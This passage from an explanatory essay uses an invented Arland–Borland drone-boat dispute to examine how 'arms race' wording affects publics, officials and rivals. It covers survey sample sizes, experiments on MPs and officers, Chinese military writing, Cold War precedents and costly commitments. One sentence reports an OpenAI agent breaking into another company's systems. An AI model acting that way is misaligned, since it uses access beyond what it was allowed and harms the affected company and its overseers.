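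Carpenter's criticism of Horowitz suggests also showing half of the readers of each version an opposition politician's reply, such as "The minister is starting the race he claims to be in". If the extra support disappears after one sentence of argument, the phrase would add little support in a real debate. But this step doubles the number of groups, and each group has to be large.

### How many people the test needs

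Say that 48 percent of people who read the control version expect Borland to order more boats, and the ministry wants to notice if "arms race" raises that to 53 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference that isn't there (the significance level). It also wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference if there is one (the power). Standard tables turn these two choices into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two shares, the number of people needed for each version is

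*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The first part is 7.84. The part in square brackets is 0.48 × 0.52 plus 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.499. Multiplying these and dividing by the square of the 0.05 difference, which is 0.0025, gives about 1,560 people per version, or roughly 4,700 for all three.

Weighting can raise the number of people needed. Pollsters usually give some answers more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a survey of 1,330 Americans early that year, reports a "design effect" of 1.68. The sample was therefore about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 790. With similar weighting, Arland would need about 2,600 people per version. It could skip the weights, because random assignment would still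 make the groups comparable. But the result would then describe the people in the sample, not the electorate.

The numbers rise steeply as the difference gets smaller, because the formula divides by its square:

| Change the ministry wants to detect | People per version, unweighted | With a design effect of 1.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points (39% to 53%, as in Gallup's survey) | 195 | 330 |
| 9 points (48% to 57%) | 480 | 800 |
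| 5 points (48% to 53%) | 1,560 | 2,600 |
| 3 points (48% to 51%) | 4,350 | 7,300 |

Testing a draft on about 200 people per version is enough to detect a change as large as the one in Gallup's survey, but one phrase is unlikely to have so large an effect. GovAI found that two messages did little, but its groups of about 500 could reliably detect only changes of roughly nine points or more in the share who agreed. The messages could still have had effects of three or four points, which might matter to a minister in a close vote.

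### Asking people in the rival country

A test at home covers only half of the minister's problem. The minister could also show translations of the same three versions to people in Borland and ask them whether Arland is likely to attack and whether Borland should buy more boats. Researchers already repeat American experiments abroad. For example, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) took questions developed mainly on Americans to Italy, Poland and Germany in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*. A sample from an ally would help Arland with the wording for that ally, but it would be a poor substitute for a sample from Borland.

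In Borland's language, the usual phrase for "arms race" may sound more like preparation for war than the original does, or may be so overused that nobody notices it. Several bilingual readers should therefore agree that the three versions differ as much in translation as they do in the original. If Borland's government punishes dissent, people there may give the answers they think are safe. Random assignment still helps, since that caution should affect all three groups, but the caution may also hide a real difference between them.

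Most people in Borland will only read news reports about Arland's statement. Gallup asked about "other nations", but the Axios headline said "until China builds them". The ministry could ask a few journalists to write a headline and first paragraph from each version, and test those too. If reporters write "arms race" whichever version they receive, the choice of phrase matters less in Borland than the minister thinks.

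Surveying thousands of people in a rival country will also attract that government's attention, and the draft may leak. A university could protect the draft by running the test with two invented countries, but that would remove the history between Arland and Borland that gives "arms race" much of its force. Testing at home first would be cheaper. If "arms race" wins no more support there than the control version, in a test large enough to detect a gain the minister would care about, the ministry can drop the phrase without paying for a survey in Borland.

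## How experts, officials and rival governments respond to race language

Even a perfect survey of Borland's public would miss the ministers, officers and legislators who decide whether to order more boats. There appears to be no published experiment on how race language changes what such people expect. Such an experiment would have to randomly vary the phrase, as in the test of Arland's three drafts, and ask officials how likely a race is. The closest studies each lack at least one of these features.

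One informal test resembles an experiment on race language, but its sample is far too small. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a Telegram channel linked to the online forum LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being an American president who learns that China has made an AI breakthrough. This crisis scenario contains much more than a phrase, so the test can't isolate the effect of race language, and the channel's members are not a sample of officials.

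In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development in a game. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that fear of falling behind, not just a taste for risk, can drive unsafe choices. But every pair played in the same kind of race, so the experiment can't show whether describing it as a race made any difference.

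### Legislators and officers

The largest experiment on politicians tested whether a story about competition gets their attention. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two researchers at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned legislators to receive a story, expert information or, as a control, only basic facts about the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

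The stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the control message, and expert information raised it by about as much. Messages about ethics and social effects worked as well as those about economics and geopolitics, whichever party the legislator belonged to. A minister therefore doesn't need to mention a rival to get legislators to read about AI. But "engagement" meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. A legislator might click because the story was alarming or because it seemed exaggerated, and nobody asked whether readers came to expect a race. A 30 percent rise can also be small in absolute terms, for example if the share who clicked rose from 10 to 13 percent.

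Research on military officers has measured beliefs about a race more directly, but without varying them at random. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the country's future generals and admirals. Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of military AI compels the United States to adopt it too also tended to trust the technology more (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Worry about a race may make officers more trusting, or officers who already trust the technology may expect rivals to want it and so see more need to keep up.

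Lushenko did vary how the military would use the AI. Officers' trust fell by 18.8 percent, compared with a baseline group, when a machine made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Officers supported the technology for battlefield decisions under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they wouldn't choose. Critics expect an arms race to put roughly this kind of pressure on a military, though the survey didn't establish that fear of rivals caused the gap between support and trust.

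A separate experiment with nearly 100 officers came closer to testing this. Each officer rated nine imaginary weapons whose features varied at random. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that a lack of oversight reduced trust even when officers read that adversaries such as China or Russia were adopting the technology. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and Lushenko asked officers about their trust in a weapon, not what they expected a rival to do next.

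### A threat that a machine would carry out

Officials also took part in an experiment reported in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), which tested whether a nuclear threat is more convincing if a machine would carry it out. The theory comes from Thomas Schelling's work on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

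In October 2024, 117 British Members of Parliament read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In every version, Vladimir Putin publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. The MPs first read a vague warning and then, in random order, two explicit nuclear threats. In one of these, Russia's AI would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

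| What MPs thought | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human launch | Nuclear threat, automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies the warning | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to defy the warning (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Making the threat explicit clearly made it more credible, but automating it didn't. The two nuclear threats differed in credibility by about half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Even so, MPs were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't reason with the machine, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome, or that they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

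The evidence of alarm comes from the public. In the first of two experiments on British citizens, explicit nuclear threats made people see Russia as more threatening and support significantly higher defence spending. Adding automation had no further measurable effect on either, though it raised people's estimate of the likelihood of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask the MPs about spending or how threatening Russia seemed, so it is unknown whether automation would have alarmed them in these ways.

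A state that gives up control over a weapon might therefore win a crisis because its rival hesitates, but end up worse off because the rival spends the following years arming. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the benefit can come long before the harm, which makes giving up control tempting. Lonergan warned that it also makes reassuring the rival harder.

Arland has no need to make this bargain at Karsund, because its boats deter by denial whether or not an operator can halt them. The minister can keep the sentence about the operator without giving up much deterrence. (A nuclear threat by an invader is also a long way from a harbour defence, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional weapons to future research.)

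The experiment also gives a reason not to treat voters as stand-ins for officials. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which more than 98 percent of the effects had the same direction for elites and the public, and almost 90 percent did not differ in size. But in their own study, automation raised the threat's credibility by about 12 points in the first public sample and hardly at all among MPs. Even if Arland's voters respond strongly to the phrase "arms race", Borland's admirals may respond weakly, perhaps because they know more about the forces involved.

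### What experts expected in 2026

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, of 111 people who work on foreign policy and security. About 87 percent had served in the US government or still did. Asked about relations between the United States and China, 54 percent said AI would increase the risk of escalation, 7 percent said it would reduce it, and 27 percent were uncertain.

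Despite this danger, most respondents still supported limits. About 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent were opposed. A ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation had 56 percent support. Thirty-eight percent favoured balancing speed and safety, and the others who expressed a view were split almost evenly between the two.

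Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a larger survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, with 362 responses. The experts surveyed thought the risks of military AI, including loss of control and rushed decisions, make conflict between great powers more likely. About 53 percent said a US–China conflict would fragment AI governance. Respondents also saw a US–China agreement as the most likely route to a binding multilateral one.

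Neither survey shows that race language caused these answers, because everyone answered the same questions and everyone who works on AI policy in Washington has heard talk of a race. The answers may instead reflect real weapons or classified briefings. Respondents to the Institute's survey ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk, which is a reason to fear escalation even without race language.

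Timing also complicates the survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Tkeshelashvili notes that the survey opened just after news of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. It closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems.

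The samples also limit what can be concluded from the answers. The Institute recruited through professional networks, invited 350 people and paid $150 to those who finished. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The Council emailed its own members and partner institutes, and 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America. Both surveys therefore describe mostly what Americans expect and contain very little about how officials in Beijing interpret what American officials say.

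Confidential surveys can reveal disagreement that public statements hide. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China and interviewed more than 50. They found a noticeable range of opinion, but many participants described "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and roughly a quarter of those surveyed noted professional pressure. A rival who listens only to speeches and panel discussions may therefore overestimate how much Americans agree.

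Either 2026 survey could have included a small experiment by mentioning an "arms race" to a random half of the respondents, but it would have detected only a large effect. By the formula used for Arland's public survey, an experiment with two groups of 55 could reliably detect a rise from 54 percent to about 79 percent, and one with two groups of 181 could detect a rise to about 68 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz got more information from their 117 MPs by showing each of them every version. They cite research finding that this design can cut the margin of error by 20 to 58 percent, and that people who guess a study's purpose seldom change their answers to suit it. In a survey of only a few dozen admirals, the added precision is probably worth the risk that some will do so.

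### How Chinese military writers read American advances

Chinese writing on military AI shows how people in a rival power see the issue, although it comes from researchers and officers, not the government. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by authors at military institutes, universities and companies. Ninety mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined.

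Interest was minimal until 2015 and then rose quickly. In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset", a strategy to preserve America's military edge with new technology. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. It beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Days later, *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) described the Chinese military's interest in the program.

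Chinese military writers took AlphaGo as a sign of how far ahead the Americans were, although it came from a Google company in London and had no military purpose. The most cited of the 140 articles analyses how AlphaGo works and what an army could do with similar technology. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned elsewhere that a country which failed to catch up in this field might never do so, "because war may not give you time".

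No American official had to boast about AlphaGo for it to have this effect, so more careful wording in Washington could not have prevented it. The Third Offset is different because it was a statement of intent. In 2017 Wang Li, of a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote that the Americans had released the strategy to widen the gap with potential opponents. Wang also wrote that they believed the next arms race would be an "intelligent" one, and concluded that China urgently needed to catch up. American words clearly supplied part of this argument, but Wang also cited the research plans and money that came with them.

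*The US Factor* argues that China's national AI plan of July 2017 followed two White House papers from 2016, and that American strategy prompted both worry and imitation in China. It also says that Chinese writers wanted to narrow the gap with the United States, not overtake it. But CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Liu Guozhi, a Chinese general, calling AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

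The 140 articles probably overstate how anxious the Chinese military was. The researchers selected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and people who write about military AI usually favour it. Such writers also gain from saying that China is behind, just as an American general does when asking for funding. A few writers dissented, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could do more harm than good.

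### What Beijing says officially

China's official statements on military AI are more guarded than an officer's article or a remark at a think-tank conference. In a position paper for the United Nations in December 2021, China urged countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

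The closest thing to a direct reply came in July 2025, when China's premier, Li Qiang, told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He spoke three days after the White House published its plan for global dominance in AI, and he proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Li did not name the United States, and a proposal of that size must have been in preparation before the American plan appeared. The speech shows how Beijing chose to present itself beside American talk of dominance, but it is not evidence that the talk changed what the Chinese military bought.

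These statements also serve China's interests. A country that believes it is behind benefits if the country ahead renounces dominance, so China might make them whether or not it felt threatened. For the same reason, American officials can't take Beijing's calls for restraint as proof that it has none of the ambitions Liu described.

Articles in the Chinese military's newspaper fall somewhere between an officer's opinion and official policy. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* translates an article from 21 January 2025 that Hu co-wrote. Editors at the paper check its contents against military and party positions, but this article appeared on page 7, in a forum for military debate. Two months earlier, a commission that advises the US Congress had called for an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The timing suggests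 the article may have been a response, but Hu had already been writing about AI and war for nine years.

Foreign listeners may miss the domestic purpose of American race language. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) includes a clip of Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Its host, Ryan Hass, says the Trump administration often uses this framing to explain its push for more energy production and less regulation. An analyst in Beijing has to judge whether Burgum's remark was about China or US energy policy.

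After years of race language, the American and Chinese presidents still pledged in November 2024 "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

Governments have reacted to claims about a weapon that hardly existed. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November the secret Gaither Report to President Eisenhower warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to catch America's bombers almost defenceless. Senator John F. Kennedy raised the "missile gap" in a Senate speech in August 1958 and later in his presidential campaign.

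The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the fear worse in November 1959 by saying that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. He was bluffing, and may have hoped to deter the Americans while his real force was small. In September 1961, US intelligence estimated, partly from satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

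By then Kennedy was president and had already sped up America's missile programmes, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev's boasts contributed to the build-up, as did the real achievement of Sputnik, the air force's desire for missiles and Kennedy's promises. But the Soviets had deployed so few missiles that a reaction to those alone would have been much smaller. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He added that the American build-up must in turn have affected those plans.

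When the United States corrected the record on the nuclear balance in 1961, it alarmed the Soviet Union. That October the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He meant to calm Americans and their allies and to warn Moscow during a crisis over Berlin. Days later the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Communist Party congress that Gilpatric was threatening the Soviet Union with force. The speech was accurate, but Soviet leaders learned from it that the Americans now knew how weak Soviet forces were.

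### Reagan's disclaimer and Andropov's reply

President Ronald Reagan tried to prevent this sort of reaction in a televised address on 23 March 1983, when he announced research into defences that could make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He conceded that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy, then said, "We seek neither military superiority nor political advantage."

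Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied in an interview that *Pravda* published four days later. He conceded that the plan might sound attractive to people who didn't know the subject. But he said the United States was still improving its offensive missiles and a shield would stop the Soviet Union from retaliating after an American first strike. He called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union".

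Reagan's disclaimer acknowledged the problem but failed because it was about intentions, while Andropov was worried about what the two kinds of weapon could do together. Soviet readers also had other reasons to discount the reassurance. Reagan had spent much of the same address describing a Soviet build-up and asking for a larger defence budget, and two weeks earlier he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

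Reagan's later offer to share the technology met the same disbelief. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan that he couldn't take the offer seriously because the United States wouldn't even share dairy equipment.

America had no missile shield in 1983, so the Soviet Union first reacted to the promise of one and to the missiles America already had. It did not try to match the shield in full. Pavel Podvig, who studied official Soviet documents, concluded in 2017 that the Soviet Union concentrated on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat such a shield.

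Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz say this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise. A government that expects an attack will probably see evidence of one in almost any speech.

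### How to read a rival's reaction

Arland's ministry will want to know whether its own announcement has provoked Borland. Some changes are better evidence than others:

| Where to look | Stronger evidence of a reaction | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Borland's defence minister cites Arland's boats and announces a new step | A retired admiral complains on television |
| Doctrine | A new manual or a leader's speech adds a mission against drone boats | An officer proposes one in a journal |
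| Budget | Money appears for boats or jammers that earlier plans did not include | Total defence spending grows at its usual rate |
| Forces | Borland moves ships or holds exercises near Karsund for the first time | Borland repeats an annual exercise |

The Chinese Communist Party's 2017 congress did not mention "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building its forces around AI. At the next congress, in October 2022, President Xi Jinping used the word three times (NDU Press, 2025). Xi's use of it is much better evidence of a change in doctrine than any number of journal articles. But it doesn't show what caused the change, because five years of American speeches, American weapons and Chinese research came between the two congresses.

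Timing can mislead even when events are only days apart. On 30 October 1961, nine days after Gilpatric's speech, the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, so it was already planned, even though it looks like a reply. Budgets take much longer to change, so a purchase that Borland makes a month after Arland's speech was almost certainly planned before the speech.

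Comparing spending that Arland may have affected with spending it didn't affect helps to rule out other causes. Suppose Borland's spending on armed boats rises by 50 percent in the year after the announcement, while its spending on army drones, which have nothing to do with Karsund, rises by 40 percent. Most of the increase in boat spending then probably reflects general enthusiasm for drones, and only the remaining 10 percentage points look like a response to Arland. Even that estimate is rough, because Borland's navy may have had its own reasons to buy boats that year.

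Those 10 points still combine the effects of Arland's words and its boats. The two effects are easiest to separate when a capability appears without official boasting, as with AlphaGo, or when the boasting has little capability behind it, as with Khrushchev's missiles. Arland could deliberately separate the announcement from the boasting by publishing a plain notice of the order in March and holding the minister's speech until September. If Borland's officials say little in the spring and demand a counter-programme in the autumn, the speech is a likely cause, unless the first boats also arrived in September.

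Borland's purchases can also suggest whether it is reacting to the boats or to the race language. Jammers and harbour nets are a response to the boats. A new national fund for "winning the AI race" looks more like a response to the phrase, particularly if Borland's leaders repeat it. But they may be quoting Arland's minister to justify purchases they had already decided on, so the quotation alone is weak evidence. Arland's diplomats can also ask in private which part of the announcement caused concern. Borland may not answer honestly, but a specific complaint, such as one about the warships that the boats have freed, gives Arland something to check and perhaps change.

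Before the speech, the ministry should write down what Borland already plans to buy and what would count as a reaction to the speech. Otherwise, the officials who already wanted 400 boats will treat whatever Borland buys next as proof that they were right.

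## Backing the words with commitments that are costly to break

When Reagan said in 1983 that the United States sought no military superiority, nothing stopped him or a later president from seeking it. Likewise, nothing stops Arland from breaking its promise that its boats will fire only within five nautical miles of the harbour mouth. Borland will take the promise more seriously if Arland would lose something by breaking it, or if the boats cannot fire outside that area.

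### Four kinds of costly signal

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) describes four kinds of costly signal and applies them to AI, with a case study on military AI and autonomy. The four kinds differ in whether the state bears the cost at the outset or later, and in whether that cost depends on the state's later behaviour.

| | The price is the same whatever the state does later | The price depends on what the state does later |
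|---|---|---|
| **The state pays at the outset** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **The state pays later** | Instalment costs | Tying hands |

A state ties its hands when it stakes something, usually its reputation, on keeping its word. CSET's examples include national policy statements, votes in international bodies and public promises to test AI models. Arland's minister could announce the five-mile limit in parliament, where the opposition would demand a resignation if a boat ever fired at six miles. A law would bind Arland more tightly, because a later government would have to repeal it in public. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal force, which would likewise show rivals a limit that a president couldn't quietly lift.

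Sunk costs are costs a state pays immediately and cannot recover. CSET mentions large investments in facilities for testing AI. Arland could build an expensive test range at Karsund before it buys any boats.

Instalment costs are costs that a state commits to keep paying in future, such as those of maintaining a system that verifies what its AI does. Arland could agree to pay a neutral team to inspect the boats every spring for ten years.

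A state also pays reducible costs at the outset, but it may recover them later. CSET gives the example of AI models that people can interpret. Arland could order targeting software whose decisions engineers can trace. This software may cost more to develop but could save money later by reducing accidents and shortening investigations.

### Why spending money proves so little

These signals differ greatly in how well they back up a promise of restraint. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Arland gains nothing if Borland distrusts it and arms. If Borland trusts it and Arland keeps its promise, Arland gains 10, mostly from lower defence spending. A restrained government would be content with that, but an aggressive one could gain 16 by winning Borland's trust and then breaking the promise.

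| Signal | Arland's gain if it keeps the promise | An aggressive Arland's gain if it breaks the promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | An aggressive Arland breaks its promise |
| Sunk cost of 8 | 2 | 8 | Both kinds of government pay, and the aggressive one still breaks its promise |
| Sunk cost of 12 | −2 | 4 | Only an aggressive Arland is willing to pay |
| Sunk cost of 17 | −7 | −1 | Neither pays |
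| Breach costs 20 | 10 | −4 | Both kinds of government keep the promise |
| Breach costs 20, but new technology raises the gain from breach to 50 | 10 | 30 | An aggressive Arland breaks its promise |

Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government also deters the restrained one. At a cost of 12, the signal is worse than useless, because only a government that plans to cheat would pay it. Instalment costs also fail, because Arland pays them whether or not it keeps its word. A promise that costs 20 to break works much better, because it holds even an aggressive government to its word and costs nothing to a government that keeps it. A deposit of 20 that Arland gets back only if it keeps its word would have the same effect.

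Patell and Guest reach these results with formal models. In their basic model, Borland can't tell from the promise which kind of government made it, because both kinds are willing to. But Borland doesn't need to know, as long as an aggressive Arland would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise.

The case against sunk costs holds only if the aggressive government has more to gain from trust than the restrained one. If the aggressive government could gain only 6, say because the boats are too weak to do much harm, a sunk cost of 8 would deter it, while a restrained government would still pay. Some measures also do more harm to a government with something to hide. Opening a drone base to inspectors costs little, but it could ruin a planned attack. Arland's minister should therefore ask how much a measure would hurt a government that was planning a war, not how much the ministry has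 spent on it.

### When power or intentions change

The last row of the table illustrates what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if its AI made doing so easy. A sum that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a breach in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need anything from them. In the table, once the aggressive government's gain rises to 50, Arland would have to raise the cost of breach from 20 to more than 40 to hold that government to its promise.

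Reputation should work better for Arland's boats, because firing a mile outside the limit wouldn't make Arland dominant, and Borland and its allies could still impose sanctions. But if a software update let the same boats close the strait, Arland could suddenly gain much more by breaking its commitment. A penalty that is large enough for 40 boats may be too small for 400, so Arland should review it whenever the fleet grows or its software changes substantially.

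Intentions can change too, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. A restrained government may lose an election, or its members may become more ambitious once they have the power to act. In their model, a rival refrains from a preventive attack only if

*p* ≤ *c* ÷ *V*

where *p* is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, *c* is what the attack would cost the rival, and *V* is what the rival would lose if it waited and the other side then used its advantage. Earlier, a preventive attack cost Borland 60, and its worst fear was a loss of 400. With those numbers it waits only if it puts the chance at 15 percent or less, and one close election in Arland could push its estimate above that. If the weapon could inflict a loss of only 100, Borland would wait even at 60 percent. Limiting what the boats can do may therefore reassure Borland more than any promise about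 the present cabinet.

Governments can also respond to the type-shift problem by appointing officials with a record of restraint, though Patell and Guest admit that an official may behave differently with much more power. Regular diplomacy helps a little more because it keeps giving the rival new evidence.

### Removing the option altogether

If Arland couldn't break its promise, Borland wouldn't have to worry about who governed Arland or what its leaders stood to gain. Patell and Guest call measures that make a promise unbreakable "foreclosure guarantees". A state could guarantee that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability, or that the system would refuse to use that ability even if its operators asked.

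Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse dangerous requests. A guarantee that covered every dangerous use might also block valuable research, because the same science can serve peaceful and military purposes. A limited system might also help its owners build a successor without the limits. Arland has a simpler version of this problem, since its next model of boat could have larger fuel tanks.

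Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", an idea that Eric Drexler described in 1987. These are weapons with built-in limits on their use in attack, such as a missile battery that can fire only after an enemy has struck. They reassure a rival only if it is sure that nobody can remove the limits or build replacements that lack them. The shields also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, because a rival gains little if the rest of the force can attack. Finally, the owner must not be able to unlock the weapon by faking an enemy strike, and an enemy must not be able to keep it locked by hiding a real one.

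A limit based on location is easier to build, because the boat has to determine only where it is, not whether a war has started, but an enemy could interfere with its satellite navigation. States already lock some weapons. Many American nuclear weapons, for example, need a code before anyone can use them. Those locks prevent unauthorised use, but they don't restrain the government that holds the codes.

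Arland could instead leave a large deposit with a neutral country, which would keep the money if a boat fired outside the limit. Deciding when to return the deposit is difficult, because Arland could wait until it had the money back and then break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest collateral that the owner can leave abroad indefinitely and still use, such as AI chips in a foreign data centre. They accept that such schemes are far outside normal defence policy.

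Penalties can also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint by one participant could bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This makes a breach harder for governments to ignore, but it also means a false accusation can do serious damage.

### When partial reassurance is enough

None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain of being overwhelmed, but real rivals are seldom that certain. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the other state will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. Patell and Guest argue that a state facing a rival with such doubts needs only to keep the rival's fear below the level that would lead it to attack.

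Suppose Borland puts each of these chances at 50 percent, assuming in each case that the earlier ones have come true. The whole sequence then has a 12.5 percent chance of happening, so Borland's expected loss is 12.5 percent of 400, or 50. A preventive attack would mean a loss of 60, so Borland waits. If Borland were certain of the first two steps, its expected loss would be 200, and Arland would have to lower the last chance from 50 to 15 percent to prevent an attack. A boast about the boats therefore makes it harder for the minister to reassure Borland, because it removes doubts that were keeping Borland calm.

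A commitment may not have to be permanent. If Borland expects to have similar boats in five years, a five-year promise may be enough.

But Borland's counter-programme costs only 15, so Borland would still start building if it faced an expected loss of 50. Patell and Guest are concerned with war, but a ministry that wants to avoid an arms race needs to reassure its rival much more.

### What an announcement can offer

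Arland can also offer confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices, such as notification or a hotline, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. CNAS also uses the term for steps a state takes alone. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, distinguish these measures from arms control, which limits weapons or reduces their number. An aggressive state could adopt most confidence-building measures without giving up much, so they are weak evidence of good intentions. Their main use is to stop an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a fight neither side wanted.

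Advance notice of tests is probably the easiest commitment to offer. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of their long-range missiles. Arland could give Borland the dates and boundaries of each live-fire trial. Borland's navy would then be less likely to mistake a trial for an attack, and it would have grounds for complaint if boats appeared outside the area. Borland's ships would probably come to watch, so Arland should assume that each trial will be observed.

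Arland could also publish its procedure for reviewing the boats, as the Pentagon does in Directive 3000.09. Borland would learn more if Arland reported the results too, such as how many designs failed each year. But a change to the rules can itself cause alarm. President Trump has ordered an update to the directive, and Patell and Guest warn that rivals might take such an update as a sign that the United States knew of some new AI capability. A government that changes its rules should explain why when it publishes them.

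Published rules also need wording that covers machines. A US bill from 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with new AI weapons might involve no people on the attacking side and end much sooner. Arland would make the same mistake if it promised that "no Arland sailor will enter Borland's waters", because the promise would not cover its uncrewed boats.

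An incidents agreement sets rules for encounters between rival forces. In the best-known example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union told their warships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. As CNAS explains, autonomous weapons make such encounters harder to manage. A captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas a machine follows its programming even when the situation has changed. A commander who sends autonomous boats into a crisis is therefore committed to whatever they do, even if he would not choose it at the time.

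An agreement between Arland and Borland could set a minimum distance between their boats, a signal that means "stay away", and a deadline for explaining any shooting. Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts may be less forgiving of an accident by an AI system than of one by a person, because they want to punish the rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine. Arland's explanation should therefore name the officer responsible for the boats and avoid blaming the software.

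That officer needs a way to reach Borland quickly. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States set up a direct line to Moscow, which CSET cites as a successful example. Private channels also let a government share details it would not publish and learn whether its reassurance is working. But a private promise is usually easy to break, because no voter or ally can object if the government breaks it. In 1962 Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left, and privately let Khrushchev know that American missiles would leave Turkey. Secrecy made the second promise easier for Kennedy to give, but it meant Khrushchev could not point to it in public. Arland should state its firing limit publicly and use private talks for the details.

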